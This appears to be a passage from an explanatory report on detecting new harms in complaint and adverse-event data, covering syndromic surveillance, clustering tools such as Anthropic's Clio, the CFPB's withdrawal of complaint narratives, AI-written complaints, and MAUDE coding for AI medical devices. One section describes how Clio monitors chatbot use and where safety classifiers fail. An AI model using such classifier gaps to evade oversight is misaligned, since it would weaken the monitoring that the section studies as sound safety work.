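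From April to August 2025, the department investigated signals from daily automated scans. It contacted dialysis networks when admissions for acute kidney failure rose during a June heat wave, and child care programs when hand, foot and mouth disease rose. The scans also detected swimmer's ear and burns from fireworks. Nobody had to choose these diagnoses for monitoring beforehand, although none of them was new.

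The scan can't separate two illnesses that doctors file under the same code. It can detect a new illness only if the total for some code or branch rises enough. When the department applied the scan to data from March 2020, COVID-19 appeared as a rise in hospital admissions for viral pneumonia. The rise was large enough to detect because so many people were seriously ill.

Consumer complaints are harder to search this way. On the CFPB's menu, "Managing an account" is under checking accounts and "Fraud or scam" is under money transfers, so the only branch that contains both is the one for all complaints. Most complainants also choose their own codes, while a diagnosis reflects a medical examination. But Burkom and colleagues note that hospitals assign diagnosis codes for billing and that the codes may arrive too late for a quick response.

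### Language models group complaints by meaning

Language models can match complaints that describe the same event in different words. A model represents each text as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. The embeddings of "Someone faked my voice" and "an AI clone of me phoned the bank" would therefore be close together, although the two texts share hardly any words. A clustering program then groups texts whose embeddings are close. One common program, k-means, starts with a chosen number of center points, assigns each text to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its texts, and repeats the last two steps until the groups settle.

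Anthropic built a system of this kind, called Clio, to study how people use its chatbot Claude (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A language model first summarizes each conversation, for example by its topic. Clio groups the summaries using embeddings and k-means, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio then arranges thousands of groups under broader headings. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, it placed 94% in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can reconstruct common topics, but the test doesn't show whether it would notice a rare one.

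Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that price, running it on all 6.6 million complaints that the CFPB received in 2025 would have cost about $3,200, if each complaint had a narrative about as long as a conversation.

Clio's main success was finding coordinated abuse. It found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together and removed them. Anthropic also used Clio to look for unexpected harms before the 2024 US elections and after it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. Most of the election-related activity Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, which its rules already prohibited.

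Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to check Anthropic's safety classifiers, the programs that flag harmful conversations. They had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was and looked for groups in which its ratings did not match the classifiers' results. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit material, and they wrongly flagged statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters. A regulator could use the same approach to find groups of complaints whose narratives suggest serious harm but whose codes suggest a minor one.

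Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio finds patterns across many conversations and is not useful for rare ones, such as a single case of extreme misuse. One reason is that k-means puts every text in some group, even a text that resembles no other. Another is that, to protect privacy, Clio discards small groups in ordinary runs, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations, according to *CLIOPATRA* (2026). Anthropic drops this rule when it uses Clio for safety, and a few authorized staff can then trace the results to individual accounts.

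Newer systems use a language model to check and revise the groups. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) gives an example from Banking77, a collection of questions from bank customers. The program had created groups for people who had forgotten their PIN, blocked it or needed to set one up, but none for people who wanted to change a working PIN. The model assigned such questions to the nearest group, but with low confidence, and flagged that a group seemed to be missing. Another step searched the collection, found 40 similar questions and added a group. The same process might work for Dana's complaint, if the model detected that "Fraud or scam" left out something important.

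Whether software can find harms that have no category yet depends largely on its instructions. The prompt in *LLM-Guided Lifecycle-Aware Clustering of Multi-Turn Customer Support Conversations* (2026) lets the model answer "No Match Found" and propose a new group. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026), which classifies the errors of language models, instead uses a prompt that forbids headings such as "Other" and lets the model ignore ambiguous items. That produces a tidy list, but an unfamiliar kind of error could easily look ambiguous and be ignored.

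People can also remove rare groups afterward. For *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), researchers clustered customer complaints with minimum group sizes between 25 and 80. Experts then merged or removed headings that were very narrow or infrequent, and a language model sorted all the complaints into the finished list. The resulting categories were based on what customers had written, but they were still fixed, so they could accommodate a new kind of problem no better than the CFPB's menu can.

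### Has software found a new hazard before people did?

No published test shows one of these systems identifying a new kind of hazard before people had noticed it, and few researchers have tried to do this. *Advocating the potential of artificial intelligence for syndrome discovery* (Ferreira, Anžel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 studies that used AI to define categories of illness for surveillance. Only two, including the MUSES study, looked for previously unseen categories. *Recent Progress in the Application of Natural Language Processing*, a review of software that searches clinical text for infectious diseases, found three papers on emerging or unknown diseases.

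After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, health department staff reading emergency-room records noticed more mentions of "methadone", "dialysis" and "oxygen" before the software did. They created a category for patients who needed medication, according to *Detecting Unanticipated Increases in Emergency Department Chief Complaint Keywords*. Because the existing system could not have detected the increase, they also developed an alarm for unexpected increases in individual words. The MUSES software later found similar clusters in the same data.

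COVID-19 is a harder test, but again the researchers ran the software afterward. New York confirmed its first case on March 1, 2020. The tree-temporal scan would have given a signal on March 13, two days before officials announced widespread community transmission. MUSES may have found weaker clusters sooner, but the earliest of its 33 highest-scoring clusters dates from March 17, when 42 people came to one hospital with coughs or smoke inhalation. By then many nurses had a name for the disease, and 10 of the 29 clusters found between March 18 and April 5 contained "covid", "coronavirus" or "19". More encouragingly, MUSES also formed emerging topics from ordinary words such as "cough" and "fever" when many patients arrived at once. Nobles and colleagues expect it to do worse with a small outbreak with common symptoms.

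The tainted coffee is a good example of a cluster with no category, but a nurse who saw nine such patients in 17 minutes would have had little need for software to notice it. Clio's discovery of coordinated accounts is probably the best evidence that clustering can reveal what people reading one text at a time would miss, although the rules already covered that abuse.

In consumer finance, complaint analyses had pointed to problems at Wells Fargo and two other companies before regulators cited the companies, according to a 2018 review by the consumer group US PIRG, quoted in the newsletter of the data vendor Cobalt Intelligence. But regulators cite a company only after investigating it, so they may have known about the problems long before the citations. Finding a company with many complaints is also easier than finding a new kind of harm.

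A convincing test would replay old complaints in order. Researchers could feed NHTSA's complaints from 2003 onward, week by week, into a program with no prior information about ignition switches. They would record when "knee" and "key" first stood out and how many false alarms came before that. The current version of MUSES would probably fail, because it looks for patients who arrive within three hours of each other, and reports about the switch arrived over more than ten years.

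### How much would a small agency have to read?

Suppose an agency receives 48,000 complaints a year, or about 130 a day. If each alert involves 20 complaints and a reader needs half a minute for each complaint, checking an alert takes ten minutes.

The agency could set an alarm on the daily count in each of 20 categories. Mathes, Lall and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection*, tested such alarms on New York data with simulated outbreaks. They set the specificity at 95%, so there were false alarms on 5% of the days without an outbreak. The best method based on counts over time detected 19% of the outbreaks. At these rates, the agency would get 20 × 365 × 5% = 365 false alarms a year and detect about one in five new harms.

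Burkom and colleagues found that word alarms flagged at least one unusual word in 10–40% of eight-hour blocks at individual hospitals. The New York epidemiologists read five clusters a day.

| What the agency reads | Alerts a year | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms on 20 category counts | 365 | 61 |
| Word alarms, three times a day | 110–440 | 18–73 |
| Five highest-scoring clusters a day | 1,825 | 304 |
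| Every complaint | none | 400 |

The row for word alarms assumes one alert per block, so the true number would be somewhat higher. The second New York test of clusters covered 266 days, or about 1,330 clusters if there were five to read every day. With feedback, 49 were highly relevant, or one in 27. That is 4.5 hours of reading for each highly relevant cluster, which seems well worth the time for a large city.

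A small agency would do much worse. It would have fewer real events to find because it covers fewer people, but false alarms wouldn't fall in proportion, since their number depends mainly on how many groups the software tests. The New York test included about 13,000 visits a day, 100 times the number of complaints this agency receives. If relevant events were also 100 times rarer, its staff would read for 304 hours a year and find less than one, when they could read every complaint in another 100 hours.

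Reading only clusters with very high scores could save the agency time, but it would probably miss most of what the staff would want to see. The 200 highest-scoring clusters in the first New York test amount to about 33 a year, or less than six hours of reading, and about four a year were relevant. When epidemiologists read five clusters a day from the version without feedback, they found relevant ones at a rate of about 44 a year. The comparison is rough because the two tests differed in other ways.

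Searching for known hazards takes far less effort. In *Innovative Uses for Syndromic Surveillance*, staff searched about 2,419 emergency visits a day for terms linked to particular diseases. They had to check only about six of those visits a day, and 58% of the ones they checked were relevant. An agency with little time will understandably prefer such searches, even though they don't help it find new hazards.

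Copied complaints would add to the false alarms. FrankonFraud's *How Copy-Paste Credit Washers Wrecked The CFPB Database*, a post on an industry blog, traces one account of identity theft that begins "In the quiet humdrum of everyday life". Over 309 days, 5,097 other people filed the same text. A word alarm would go off for "humdrum", and a clustering program would find an unusually tight group. An agency can remove exact copies before running either tool. The analysis in FrankonFraud's *How the CFPB Complaint Database Was Overrun* (2026) replaced dates, dollar amounts and other numbers with fixed markers, then looked for identical wording. This method misses reworded templates.

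## What is lost when complaint texts are withheld or written by AI?

Most methods for finding new harms depend on complaint narratives, which the CFPB stopped publishing on August 14, 2026. By then, many complainants were copying their narratives from templates or having language models write them.

### What outsiders can no longer read

The CFPB had published complaint narratives since 2015 if the complainant agreed, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB ends publication of consumer complaint narratives* (2026). In *How the CFPB Complaint Database Was Overrun by Credit Washers*, McKenna (2026) counted published narratives for only 3.8 million of 17.1 million complaints, or 22%.

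The CFPB's decision covers only narratives and data visualizations, so the coded fields remain public, including the product, issue, company and company response. The agency is moving previously published narratives to its Freedom of Information Act reading room. It also promises to disclose "certain data" on request but does not say whether that includes new narratives.

The CFPB still collects narratives, and its staff and partner agencies can read as much as before. CFPB staff could probably read many more. A published narrative of average length takes roughly 45 seconds to read. At that rate, the 829,000 complaints in 2025 about products other than credit reporting would take about 10,400 hours, or a year's work for about five people. The credit reporting complaints would require about 36 more people.

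But outsiders sometimes notice what an agency has missed. Years before the recall, the Wisconsin trooper who investigated the Cobalt crash found five similar complaints on NHTSA's website. Someone who suspects that criminals are using copied voices against banks can no longer search new CFPB complaints for cases like Dana's. Researchers outside the government also can't compare new codes with narratives to check how often the codes are wrong. Companies lose the narratives too, which Tal (2026), in *CFPB's removal of customer complaint data is a major mistake*, calls a vital source of business intelligence for the financial industry. A bank could presumably have used them to learn about a fraud at a competitor before its own customers fell for it.

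In *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers*, Jacobs (2026) describes repeatedly using the narratives as a data reporter at ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom. One borrower called a tribal lender's loan the "textbook definition" of loansharking. In its investigation of that tribe's lending companies, ProPublica quoted the same borrower objecting to a 790% interest rate and to owing more than $11,000 on a $1,200 loan. A code could have recorded that the complaint was about the loan's cost, but not those numbers. But very expensive loans are an old problem, so here the narrative helped explain a known harm rather than reveal a new one.

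Reporters can still do some of this work with codes alone. According to the National Consumer Law Center (2026), Jacobs reported in March 2026 that TransUnion and Experian had sharply reduced the share of complaints they resolved in customers' favor. The companies' response codes can show such a change but not its cause.

### Do the CFPB's reasons hold up?

The CFPB argues that complaint narratives are one-sided, unverified and unrepresentative, and that they don't always describe violations of the law. It concludes that they have minimal use, can mislead consumers and needlessly harm companies' reputations. Pluta (2026), in *I Led the Team That Built the CFPB's Complaint Database*, disputes all four criticisms. How much each criticism matters depends on whether the reader wants to compare companies or find a hazard.

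Unrepresentative complaints are a serious problem for comparing companies. A bank may attract more complaints because it has more customers, or because someone in a popular video told them to complain. Pluta points out that the CFPB never claimed its complaints were representative and that Amazon, Google and Yelp publish unrepresentative reviews too, but neither fact makes the comparisons sounder. For finding hazards, a representative sample would be worse than complaints, which come disproportionately from people with problems. If a new fraud affects one customer in 100,000, a survey of 1,000 randomly chosen customers has about a 1% chance of reaching even one victim.

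Pluta says the CFPB published a narrative only after the company confirmed that the complainant was a customer. Erie Meyer, a former chief technologist at the CFPB, adds in Protect Borrowers' *Bureau Announces Plans to Suppress Consumer Complaint Information* (2026) that companies had two weeks to respond before publication. These safeguards establish who is complaining but not whether the story is true. Consumer Finance Monitor, which presents the industry's view, says many people assumed the government had vetted the complaints, and that complaints against the wrong company were "not an isolated occurrence". If the check worked as Pluta describes, it should have kept most of those out, but neither side gives a number. A false story mostly wastes the time of an investigator looking for hazards, who can check it before acting on it.

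Pluta answers the charge of one-sidedness by pointing out that the database has a field for the company's side, which companies requested. If companies said more, readers would also learn more about hazards. For example, if Dana's bank replied publicly that her voice had matched, readers would learn how the fraud worked.

A new harm may break no rule because nobody foresaw it, so the fact that complaints don't always describe violations is a poor objection to using narratives to find new harms. The objection is reasonable if someone treats the database as a record of lawbreaking, but Pluta says it was never meant to be one.

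All four criticisms also apply to the coded complaints that remain public. Dana's complaint still counts against her bank, and withholding her text doesn't make it any more verified or representative. The decision therefore removes the part of the database most useful for finding hazards and keeps the counts that people are most likely to misuse to compare companies. The CFPB could reasonably answer that a vivid accusation damages a company more than a number does, and that the law requires it to maintain the database.

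Its claim of minimal use is harder to defend. Jou and colleagues found that banks with complaints in the database lost uninsured deposits and offered higher interest rates in response. Deposits did not fall in the same way when the complaints included how the customer expected the problem to be resolved. The menus don't record this, so some depositors may have been reading the narratives, though they could also have been reacting to the underlying problems.

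When the CFPB faced similar objections in 2019, it kept the complaints public and added disclaimers that they were unproven and not necessarily representative, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump's consumer agency says you shouldn't trust its own complaint database* (2019). Pluta also says that before the CFPB began publishing narratives, it took public comments for 60 days and received 137 substantive filings and about 30,000 letters. He says there was no such process for the 2026 decision.

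Consumer groups make two further arguments in the National Consumer Law Center's *Trump Administration Removes Consumer Reports from Public Database*. Adam Rust of the Consumer Federation of America says immediate information matters most when new threats spike after natural disasters. This is a good argument for publishing narratives quickly, and old texts in a reading room don't meet that need. Mike Litt of PIRG says companies fix problems because complaints are public. Companies may have less reason to do so now, but their response codes are still public, and it is unclear how much of the pressure came from the narratives.

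### How many complaints do language models write?

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, used word frequencies to estimate the share of AI-written text. They took complaints from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and used a language model to reduce each one to bullet points, then expand these into a full complaint. They compared word frequencies in the human and AI versions, then found the mixture of the two that best matched newer complaints.

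Suppose a word appears in 1% of human sentences and 6% of AI sentences (these numbers are invented). If it appears in 1.9% of sentences in new complaints, the AI share α satisfies

1.9% = (1 − α) × 1% + α × 6%

so α is 18%. The actual method uses many words at once.

The estimated share of AI text rose from 1.5% before ChatGPT, which must be error, to 15.3% by August 2023 and 17.7% by August 2024. When Liang and colleagues tested the method on a mixture that was 17.5% AI text, it returned 19.4%, so the 2024 figure may be about two points too high. But the method can't reliably detect AI text that people have edited heavily or that closely imitates human writing, so the researchers suggest treating their results as a lower bound.

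*The adoption and efficacy of large language models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2026) reports a lower figure, 9.8% of complaints in March 2024. The study counted a complaint as AI-written only if a detection program gave it an AI score of at least 99%, which probably misses many complaints written only partly by AI.

Both estimates are more than two years old, and the current share is probably higher. The CFPB's annual report attributes part of the growth in complaints to AI tools but doesn't estimate how many complaints those tools wrote.

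### Copied letters were common before ChatGPT

Copying is easier to measure. McKenna, a fraud analyst who used Claude to prepare and write his report, found that 43% of published narratives, and 59% of those from 2025, matched at least one other word for word. Some of these matches are innocent, because one person can send the same text to all three national credit bureaus. A stricter count includes only groups of nearly identical narratives that came from at least three states on at least three dates. These groups made up 39% of the narratives long enough to compare, and 54% in 2025.

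Language models didn't start this trend, since the stricter figure had already reached 36% in 2022 and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that year. McKenna links the 2022 jump to dispute letters that spread on social media. More recent growth coincided with software that rewords letters automatically. In one family of 9,617 complaints, 9,345 had unique wording. Only 103 narratives in the collection contained a chatbot's opening line, such as an offer to help, but most people who use a chatbot presumably delete it.

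National Mortgage News' *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes* reports that the credit bureaus and their trade groups have objected to "meritless" and robot-generated complaints. McKenna's numbers are evidence of duplication but not of a lack of merit, because a person with a genuine problem can use a template. Two of the common letters are the Federal Trade Commission's sample letter with "dispute" changed to "delete".

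McKenna also argues that templates work, because 45.8% of complaints in the stricter template group ended in non-monetary relief, such as a corrected credit report, compared with 20.6% of the others. About half of this gap may instead come from differences in which companies the complaints targeted. The three national credit bureaus were the target of 90% of the template complaints and 40% of the rest. In 2025, companies gave non-monetary relief in 40% of credit reporting complaints and roughly 15% of others. At those rates, the difference in targets alone would produce relief in 37.5% of template complaints and 25% of the rest.

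Templates can hide a new harm. The most common template letter cites sections of the Fair Credit Reporting Act and demands the deletion of accounts, without saying what happened. People filed one version of it 30,110 times, word for word. If some of them had suffered a new kind of credit reporting error, no person or program could tell from the text. Templates can also suggest a hazard that doesn't exist. Another letter, with variants in 19,310 complaints, blames a late payment on a billing system error. An analyst who mistook these complaints for independent reports would suspect a widespread software failure.

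McKenna could measure all this because the narratives were public. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis on new complaints.

### Clearer complaints may contain fewer clues

AI help does benefit complainants. In Shin and colleagues' data, companies gave some form of relief in 49.3% of the complaints that were probably AI-written and 39.9% of those that were probably human-written. People who use AI may differ from those who don't, so Shin and colleagues also compared ZIP codes by internet access and by the share of residents who speak another language at home, both of which predict AI use. If these two factors affect relief only through AI use, the comparison isolates the effect of AI writing, which raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points. That "only" is a strong assumption, but it is supported by the fact that neither factor had a significant relationship with relief before ChatGPT.

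In three experiments with a total of 1,010 people, participants playing complaint handlers were more likely to offer relief when a language model had improved a complaint's presentation without changing the facts. This benefit may go mainly to people who need it, because those with a lower chance of relief were more likely to use AI. The benefit could shrink if companies let software decide complaints, since Priest found that writing style barely affected how often AI systems awarded money.

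These studies measured relief but not whether a regulator learned more about the problem. A regulator might often learn more when a chatbot helps write the complaint. Someone who struggles with written English might write only that the bank had lost her money, while a chatbot could ask how it happened and then include the fact that a voice was copied. The chatbot could also supply a name for what happened, and if most victims then used the same name, an alarm based on the words in complaints would go off sooner.

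But a chatbot could also leave out the most useful detail. Suppose Dana's own draft mentioned that the caller had repeated a phrase from her voicemail greeting, a clue to where the criminals got her voice. A model asked for a firm, professional complaint might write that "an unauthorized party accessed my account" and omit the greeting, which has little bearing on a refund. The driver's knee was a similar detail in the early complaints about GM's ignition switch.

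No one has measured how often this happens in real complaints. Liang and colleagues mention that AI may make writing more uniform, but they did not test this. The closest evidence is Priest's audit, which flagged material changes in a minority of AI rewrites. A change was material if it could reasonably affect the remedy, so the loss of the voicemail greeting would probably not have counted. Priest also gave the models a full complaint and told them to keep every fact, while a real complainant may give a chatbot only two lines.

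Researchers could measure the loss by adapting the procedure Liang and colleagues used to create AI text. They would have a model reduce old narratives from the CFPB's reading room to bullet points and expand them again, then count how many of the unusual details remained.

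## What do reports about AI medical devices fail to record?

Details such as the driver's knee or Dana's voicemail greeting can help only if somebody notices a problem and describes it. With AI medical devices, an individual may see nothing wrong. A program that estimates disease risk can be badly wrong across a hundred patients without any single case contradicting it.

### Event types designed for hardware

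The FDA's Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database receives mandatory reports from manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals. Its three main event types are death, injury and malfunction. A malfunction is a failure to perform as intended, and manufacturers must report one if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. These rules date from 1995 and work well for a hip implant that breaks, because the event has a single patient, date and broken part.

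In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined 943 MAUDE reports from 2010 to 2023 that they had linked to a set of 823 AI devices. Manufacturers and others had coded 857 of these reports (91%) as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and 2 as deaths. Malfunctions made up 77% of reports for devices without AI.

A few products account for most of the reports. A system that identifies bacteria had 319 and a blood glucose monitor had 275, together 63% of the total. According to the paper, fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports, but its table implies a lower figure, because the four product types with the most reports had 776, or 82%. The high counts don't show that the bacteria system and the glucose monitor are unsafe. These products may have more users than other devices, or manufacturers that report more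 diligently, and MAUDE doesn't record how often anyone uses a device.

The location of the event was missing from every AI device report and from 90% of all device reports. This matters for AI because a device may work well in one hospital and badly in another. The date was missing from 32% of the AI reports, compared with 22% of all reports, and the reporter's occupation from 30%, compared with 13%. Because so many of the AI reports concern two products, these gaps may be due more to two manufacturers than to AI devices in general.

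Both deaths involved users of the glucose monitor, and both narratives describe the death as unrelated to the device. In one, a woman called to report that her husband had died, and the manufacturer later learned that the device had played no part. (Among all devices, the more worrying error is the opposite one, since about one reported death in six is coded as something else.)

Babic and colleagues also object to the code "injury" in a report about software that analyzes blood flow in the heart. A patient received a negative result, but later had serious chest pain and needed urgent catheterization. The company found that the software had worked and that one of its analysts had made a mistake. The code is still arguably correct, because the FDA's rules list user error among the possible causes of a reportable event. But "injury" only describes what happened to the patient, so readers can't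 tell from the code whether the AI was involved.

Some failures produce no report. If a hospital buys a program to help decide which patients to see first, and the doctors find it useless and ignore it, they probably won't think of this as a malfunction. Indirect harm, such as a late diagnosis after a wrong result, is also easy to overlook. Citeline's *MHRA Issues Guidance On Recognizing And Reporting Medtech Software Adverse Events* reports that the UK regulator considers indirect harm the most likely outcome of an incident with medical software. In *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, a plan for a review of US, British and Australian records, Kale, Dattani and colleagues (2024) expected to find especially few reports of such harm.

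### A wrong prediction that nobody can report

Individual reports can't capture a mismatch between the risk a device predicts and how often the disease occurs across a group of patients. Babic and colleagues describe a hypothetical device that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, when 30 of them have it.

The device seems to have been right about the 30 patients with the disease. The other 70 are healthy, but the device gave each of them a 20% chance of being healthy, and outcomes with a 20% chance are common. No doctor could call any one of these predictions a malfunction.

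Taken together, the predictions are plainly wrong. If the probabilities were accurate, about 80 of the 100 patients would have the disease, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4. The actual number, 30, is 12.5 standard deviations lower. Even ten patients would be enough to show a problem if only three had the disease, because a result that low would occur less than once in 1,000 times if the probabilities were accurate. But somebody would have to record the outcome for all ten, including those with no reason to complain.

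Collecting more complaints would not solve this. Even if all 70 healthy patients reported a false alarm, an analyst could not tell the bad device from an accurate one without knowing how many patients each had assessed. An accurate device that gave 350 patients an 80% chance would also produce about 70 false alarms, because 20% of 350 is 70.

### Drift, shift and instability

Babic and colleagues describe three ways an AI device can fail without a reportable event. Let x stand for a patient's characteristics, such as age, weight and test results, and y for whether the patient has the disease.

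Concept drift is a change in the relationship between patients' characteristics and their risk. It can happen over time, or when a hospital in California adopts a tool developed for patients in New York. The device still works as designed, but the relationship it learned no longer holds.

Covariate shift is a change in the mix of patients while the relationship between x and y stays the same. Suppose a program detects 95% of pneumonia cases in younger patients and 70% in older ones (these numbers are invented). If 80% of the pneumonia patients in its tests were younger, it detected 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90% of cases overall. In a hospital where 80% of them are older, the same program detects only 75%, so it misses 25 cases per 100 instead of 10.

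Instability means that similar patients get very different results. A stable program f satisfies

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × d(x, x′)

where d(x, x′) is the distance between two patients' characteristics and L is a fixed number. If L is small, a small difference between patients can change the result only slightly. Suppose a skin cancer program relies on the contrast between a mole and the skin around it. It might then label harmless moles as malignant more often in pale patients, and two people who are alike in every medically relevant way would get opposite answers.

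Changes in a hospital's mix of patients or in what a symptom implies aren't malfunctions, deaths or injuries. Instability affects individual patients, but detecting it requires comparing at least two, and a report usually describes one. If the pneumonia program misses a case and the patient becomes seriously ill, that event may be reportable. But the program missed 10 in 100 cases even in its original tests, so a report of one missed case wouldn't show whether its performance had changed.

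### What the software code can distinguish

Besides an event type, MAUDE reports have more detailed codes, which the FDA shares with other countries through the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF). The seven groups of codes cover the device problem, the component, the patient's symptoms, the consequences for the patient, and the method, findings and conclusion of the manufacturer's investigation.

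The device problem codes have 27 top-level headings, A01 to A27, of which A11 is "Computer software". Find-A-Code's *XE85E Computer software problem* lists the equivalent heading in the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. Its eight sub-headings include security, data backup, network problems and "Program or algorithm execution problem", but none is specific to AI. The codes therefore don't distinguish a trained model from ordinary software, or biased training data from a programming mistake.

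Many AI errors probably don't get the software code, A11. IMDRF (2026), in its guide to choosing codes, gives the example of a program that flags chest X-rays with signs of pneumonia. The program misses the disease in a 73-year-old patient with chronic lung disease, who ends up in intensive care. The manufacturer finds that its training data included too few elderly patients with other illnesses. IMDRF codes the device problem as "False Negative Result", under A09, "Output". An analyst who counted A11 codes to find AI failures would miss this one and include many crashes that had nothing to do with AI.

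The example also has two codes that do mention AI, one for a training or validation problem found in the investigation and one for a cause traced to that process. Oracle's *IMDRF/FDA codes updates* dates them to March 2022. They are an improvement because analysts can search for them, but FDA's *How to Code an MDR Adverse Event Report* reserves the investigation codes for manufacturers and limits hospitals and importers to the first four groups of codes. A hospital that suspects that a program works poorly for older patients can write that in the narrative but can't enter either AI code.

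These two codes are also broad. The FDA's definition of the second, reproduced in CISMeF's *Cause Traced to Artificial Intelligence Training/Validation Process*, covers any problem traced to the process or data used to train or validate an AI. That includes unrepresentative data, but it doesn't obviously include concept drift, since the training may have been faultless at the time. In the pneumonia example, the fault appeared only after an update meant to improve the detection of other conditions. The guide's codes for this example don't record the update or the group of patients affected.

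Codes for missing information don't help much either. Every group has a code for "not available" or "insufficient information", and according to the guide, a report can be "fully and correctly coded" even if the manufacturer knows only the device's name. A fully coded report is therefore no evidence that anyone knows what happened, although, as the guide argues, these codes are better than a blank field, which might be an oversight.

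### Have regulators added codes for AI since then?

The IMDRF releases from 2022 to 2026 added very few device problem codes. The 2022 release introduced nine, and the release notes of IMDRF (2023), IMDRF (2024) and IMDRF (2026) list another ten, all from 2023 and 2024. None of the 19 is under A11. The 2026 release changed the wording of 43 codes, including A11, but added none.

Adding new codes also takes time. FDA's *MDR Adverse Event Codes* says that the agency no longer adds codes at manufacturers' request and refers them to the international forum, which updates its list about once a year. In the latest cycle, IMDRF (2026) received 380 change requests and accepted 128 changes. The deadline for the next cycle was September 1, 2026, so someone who noticed a new kind of failure in October would have to wait for the following cycle.

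The guide advises manufacturers that need more specific headings to create their own beneath the official ones and report under the official ones. This keeps the international list consistent, but a manufacturer could have a precise internal heading for a new AI fault while the regulator receives only "False Negative Result".

The FDA is changing the database more than the codes. In March 2026, it announced that its new Adverse Event Monitoring System would replace MAUDE in May, as well as the separate databases for drugs, vaccines and food. *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes nearly real-time data and better analytical tools, and notes that the FDA would stop supporting some adverse event codes. Faster publication should help outsiders who look for sudden failures, but the new system can't show how many patients a device has assessed if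 nobody reports that number.

### Half of the recalled devices had no reports

Recalls can be used to check how much the reports reveal. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by August 2024. They searched MAUDE for reports on each device and searched regulators' websites in 18 European countries for manufacturers' safety notices. They then sorted the problems under the 27 international headings.

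Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices (4.8%). For 22 of those 43, the researchers found neither a MAUDE report nor a European notice, so someone who relied on these two sources would have had no warning about half of the recalled devices. Some manufacturers may have discovered the fault in their own tests before it affected anyone. The researchers also matched records by device and company name, so they may have missed some.

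| Device problem | Devices with this code | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| A11 Computer software | 38 | 11 (29%) |
| A23 Usage | 31 | 12 (39%) |
| A09 Output | 26 | 10 (38%) |
| A26 Insufficient information | 18 | 9 (50%) |

A software code was hardly more informative about recalls than the existence of a report. Devices with a software code had a recall rate well above the overall 4.8%, but manufacturers had also recalled 21 of the 77 devices (27%) with any report or notice.

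Usage problems and insufficient information were more closely linked to recalls. After adjusting for other characteristics, Ren and colleagues estimated that each was associated with roughly triple the recall rate, but the plausible range for both ran from a slight decrease to more than a tenfold increase. Reports filed after a recall may have contributed to this association, since the researchers counted all reports up to August 2024. If the association is real, it is awkward for a regulator, because "insufficient information" would be among the best warnings that the codes provide.

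The study also found that manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. Much of this difference disappeared after adjustment. For a typical device with no reported problems, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one.

### Performance reports, labels and new codes

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers send the FDA a report every quarter if they have substantially changed a device's training data or the conditions in which people use it. The reports would also cover performance in different groups of patients. Manufacturers would look for instability by comparing pairs of similar patients and testing the device with inputs altered to cause errors.

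Such reports could reveal the shift in the pneumonia example quite quickly. Suppose a hospital confirms 40 cases of pneumonia in a quarter. A program that detects 90% of cases should miss about 4 of them, while one that detects 75% should miss about 10. If the program were still detecting 90%, it would miss 10 or more by chance only about 0.5% of the time.

Missed cases are hard to learn about. If radiologists eventually read every X-ray and the program only changes the order, the hospital can compare the program's answers with theirs. But if the program's result determines who gets further tests, the patients it clears may never get a correct diagnosis, and the cases it missed won't appear in the quarterly report. The paper acknowledges that manufacturers may also not know that a hospital's patients have changed, and somebody has to decide which changes count as substantial.

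The choice of measure matters too. If the device in the earlier example gave all 100 patients a 30% chance, it would pass a test of whether its probabilities were accurate on average, but it couldn't tell the sick from the healthy. Babic and colleagues suggest that the FDA propose the measures in draft guidance and ask companies to comment. IMDRF's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) moves in a similar direction by treating monitoring and real-world performance as parts of an AI device's life cycle.

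Labels are an easier remedy. Babic and colleagues support a proposal by the legal scholar Sara Gerke for a label, similar to the nutrition label on food, that would state whom the developers trained and tested the device on. If the label shows that the test subjects were white men aged 35 to 49 in New York, a doctor treating a young Black woman in California has reason for caution, but the label doesn't show whether the device performs worse for that patient.

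Labels could also prevent some user errors. Some programs give a patient's risk as log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of disease. A result of 0 means a probability of 50%, but a busy doctor could easily read it as no risk. The program would have worked correctly, and MAUDE has no event type for a misunderstanding that hasn't yet seriously hurt anyone. A line on the label explaining the scale would be easy to add.

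New codes would mainly help with faults that someone has already found. The forum could let hospitals enter the existing AI codes, and it could add codes for a fault introduced by an update or for worse performance in one group of patients. Analysts could then find all such reports without reading every narrative. But the person who picks the code usually knows about only one patient, so a longer list of codes would not help her discover that the device's other predictions of 80% were also too high.

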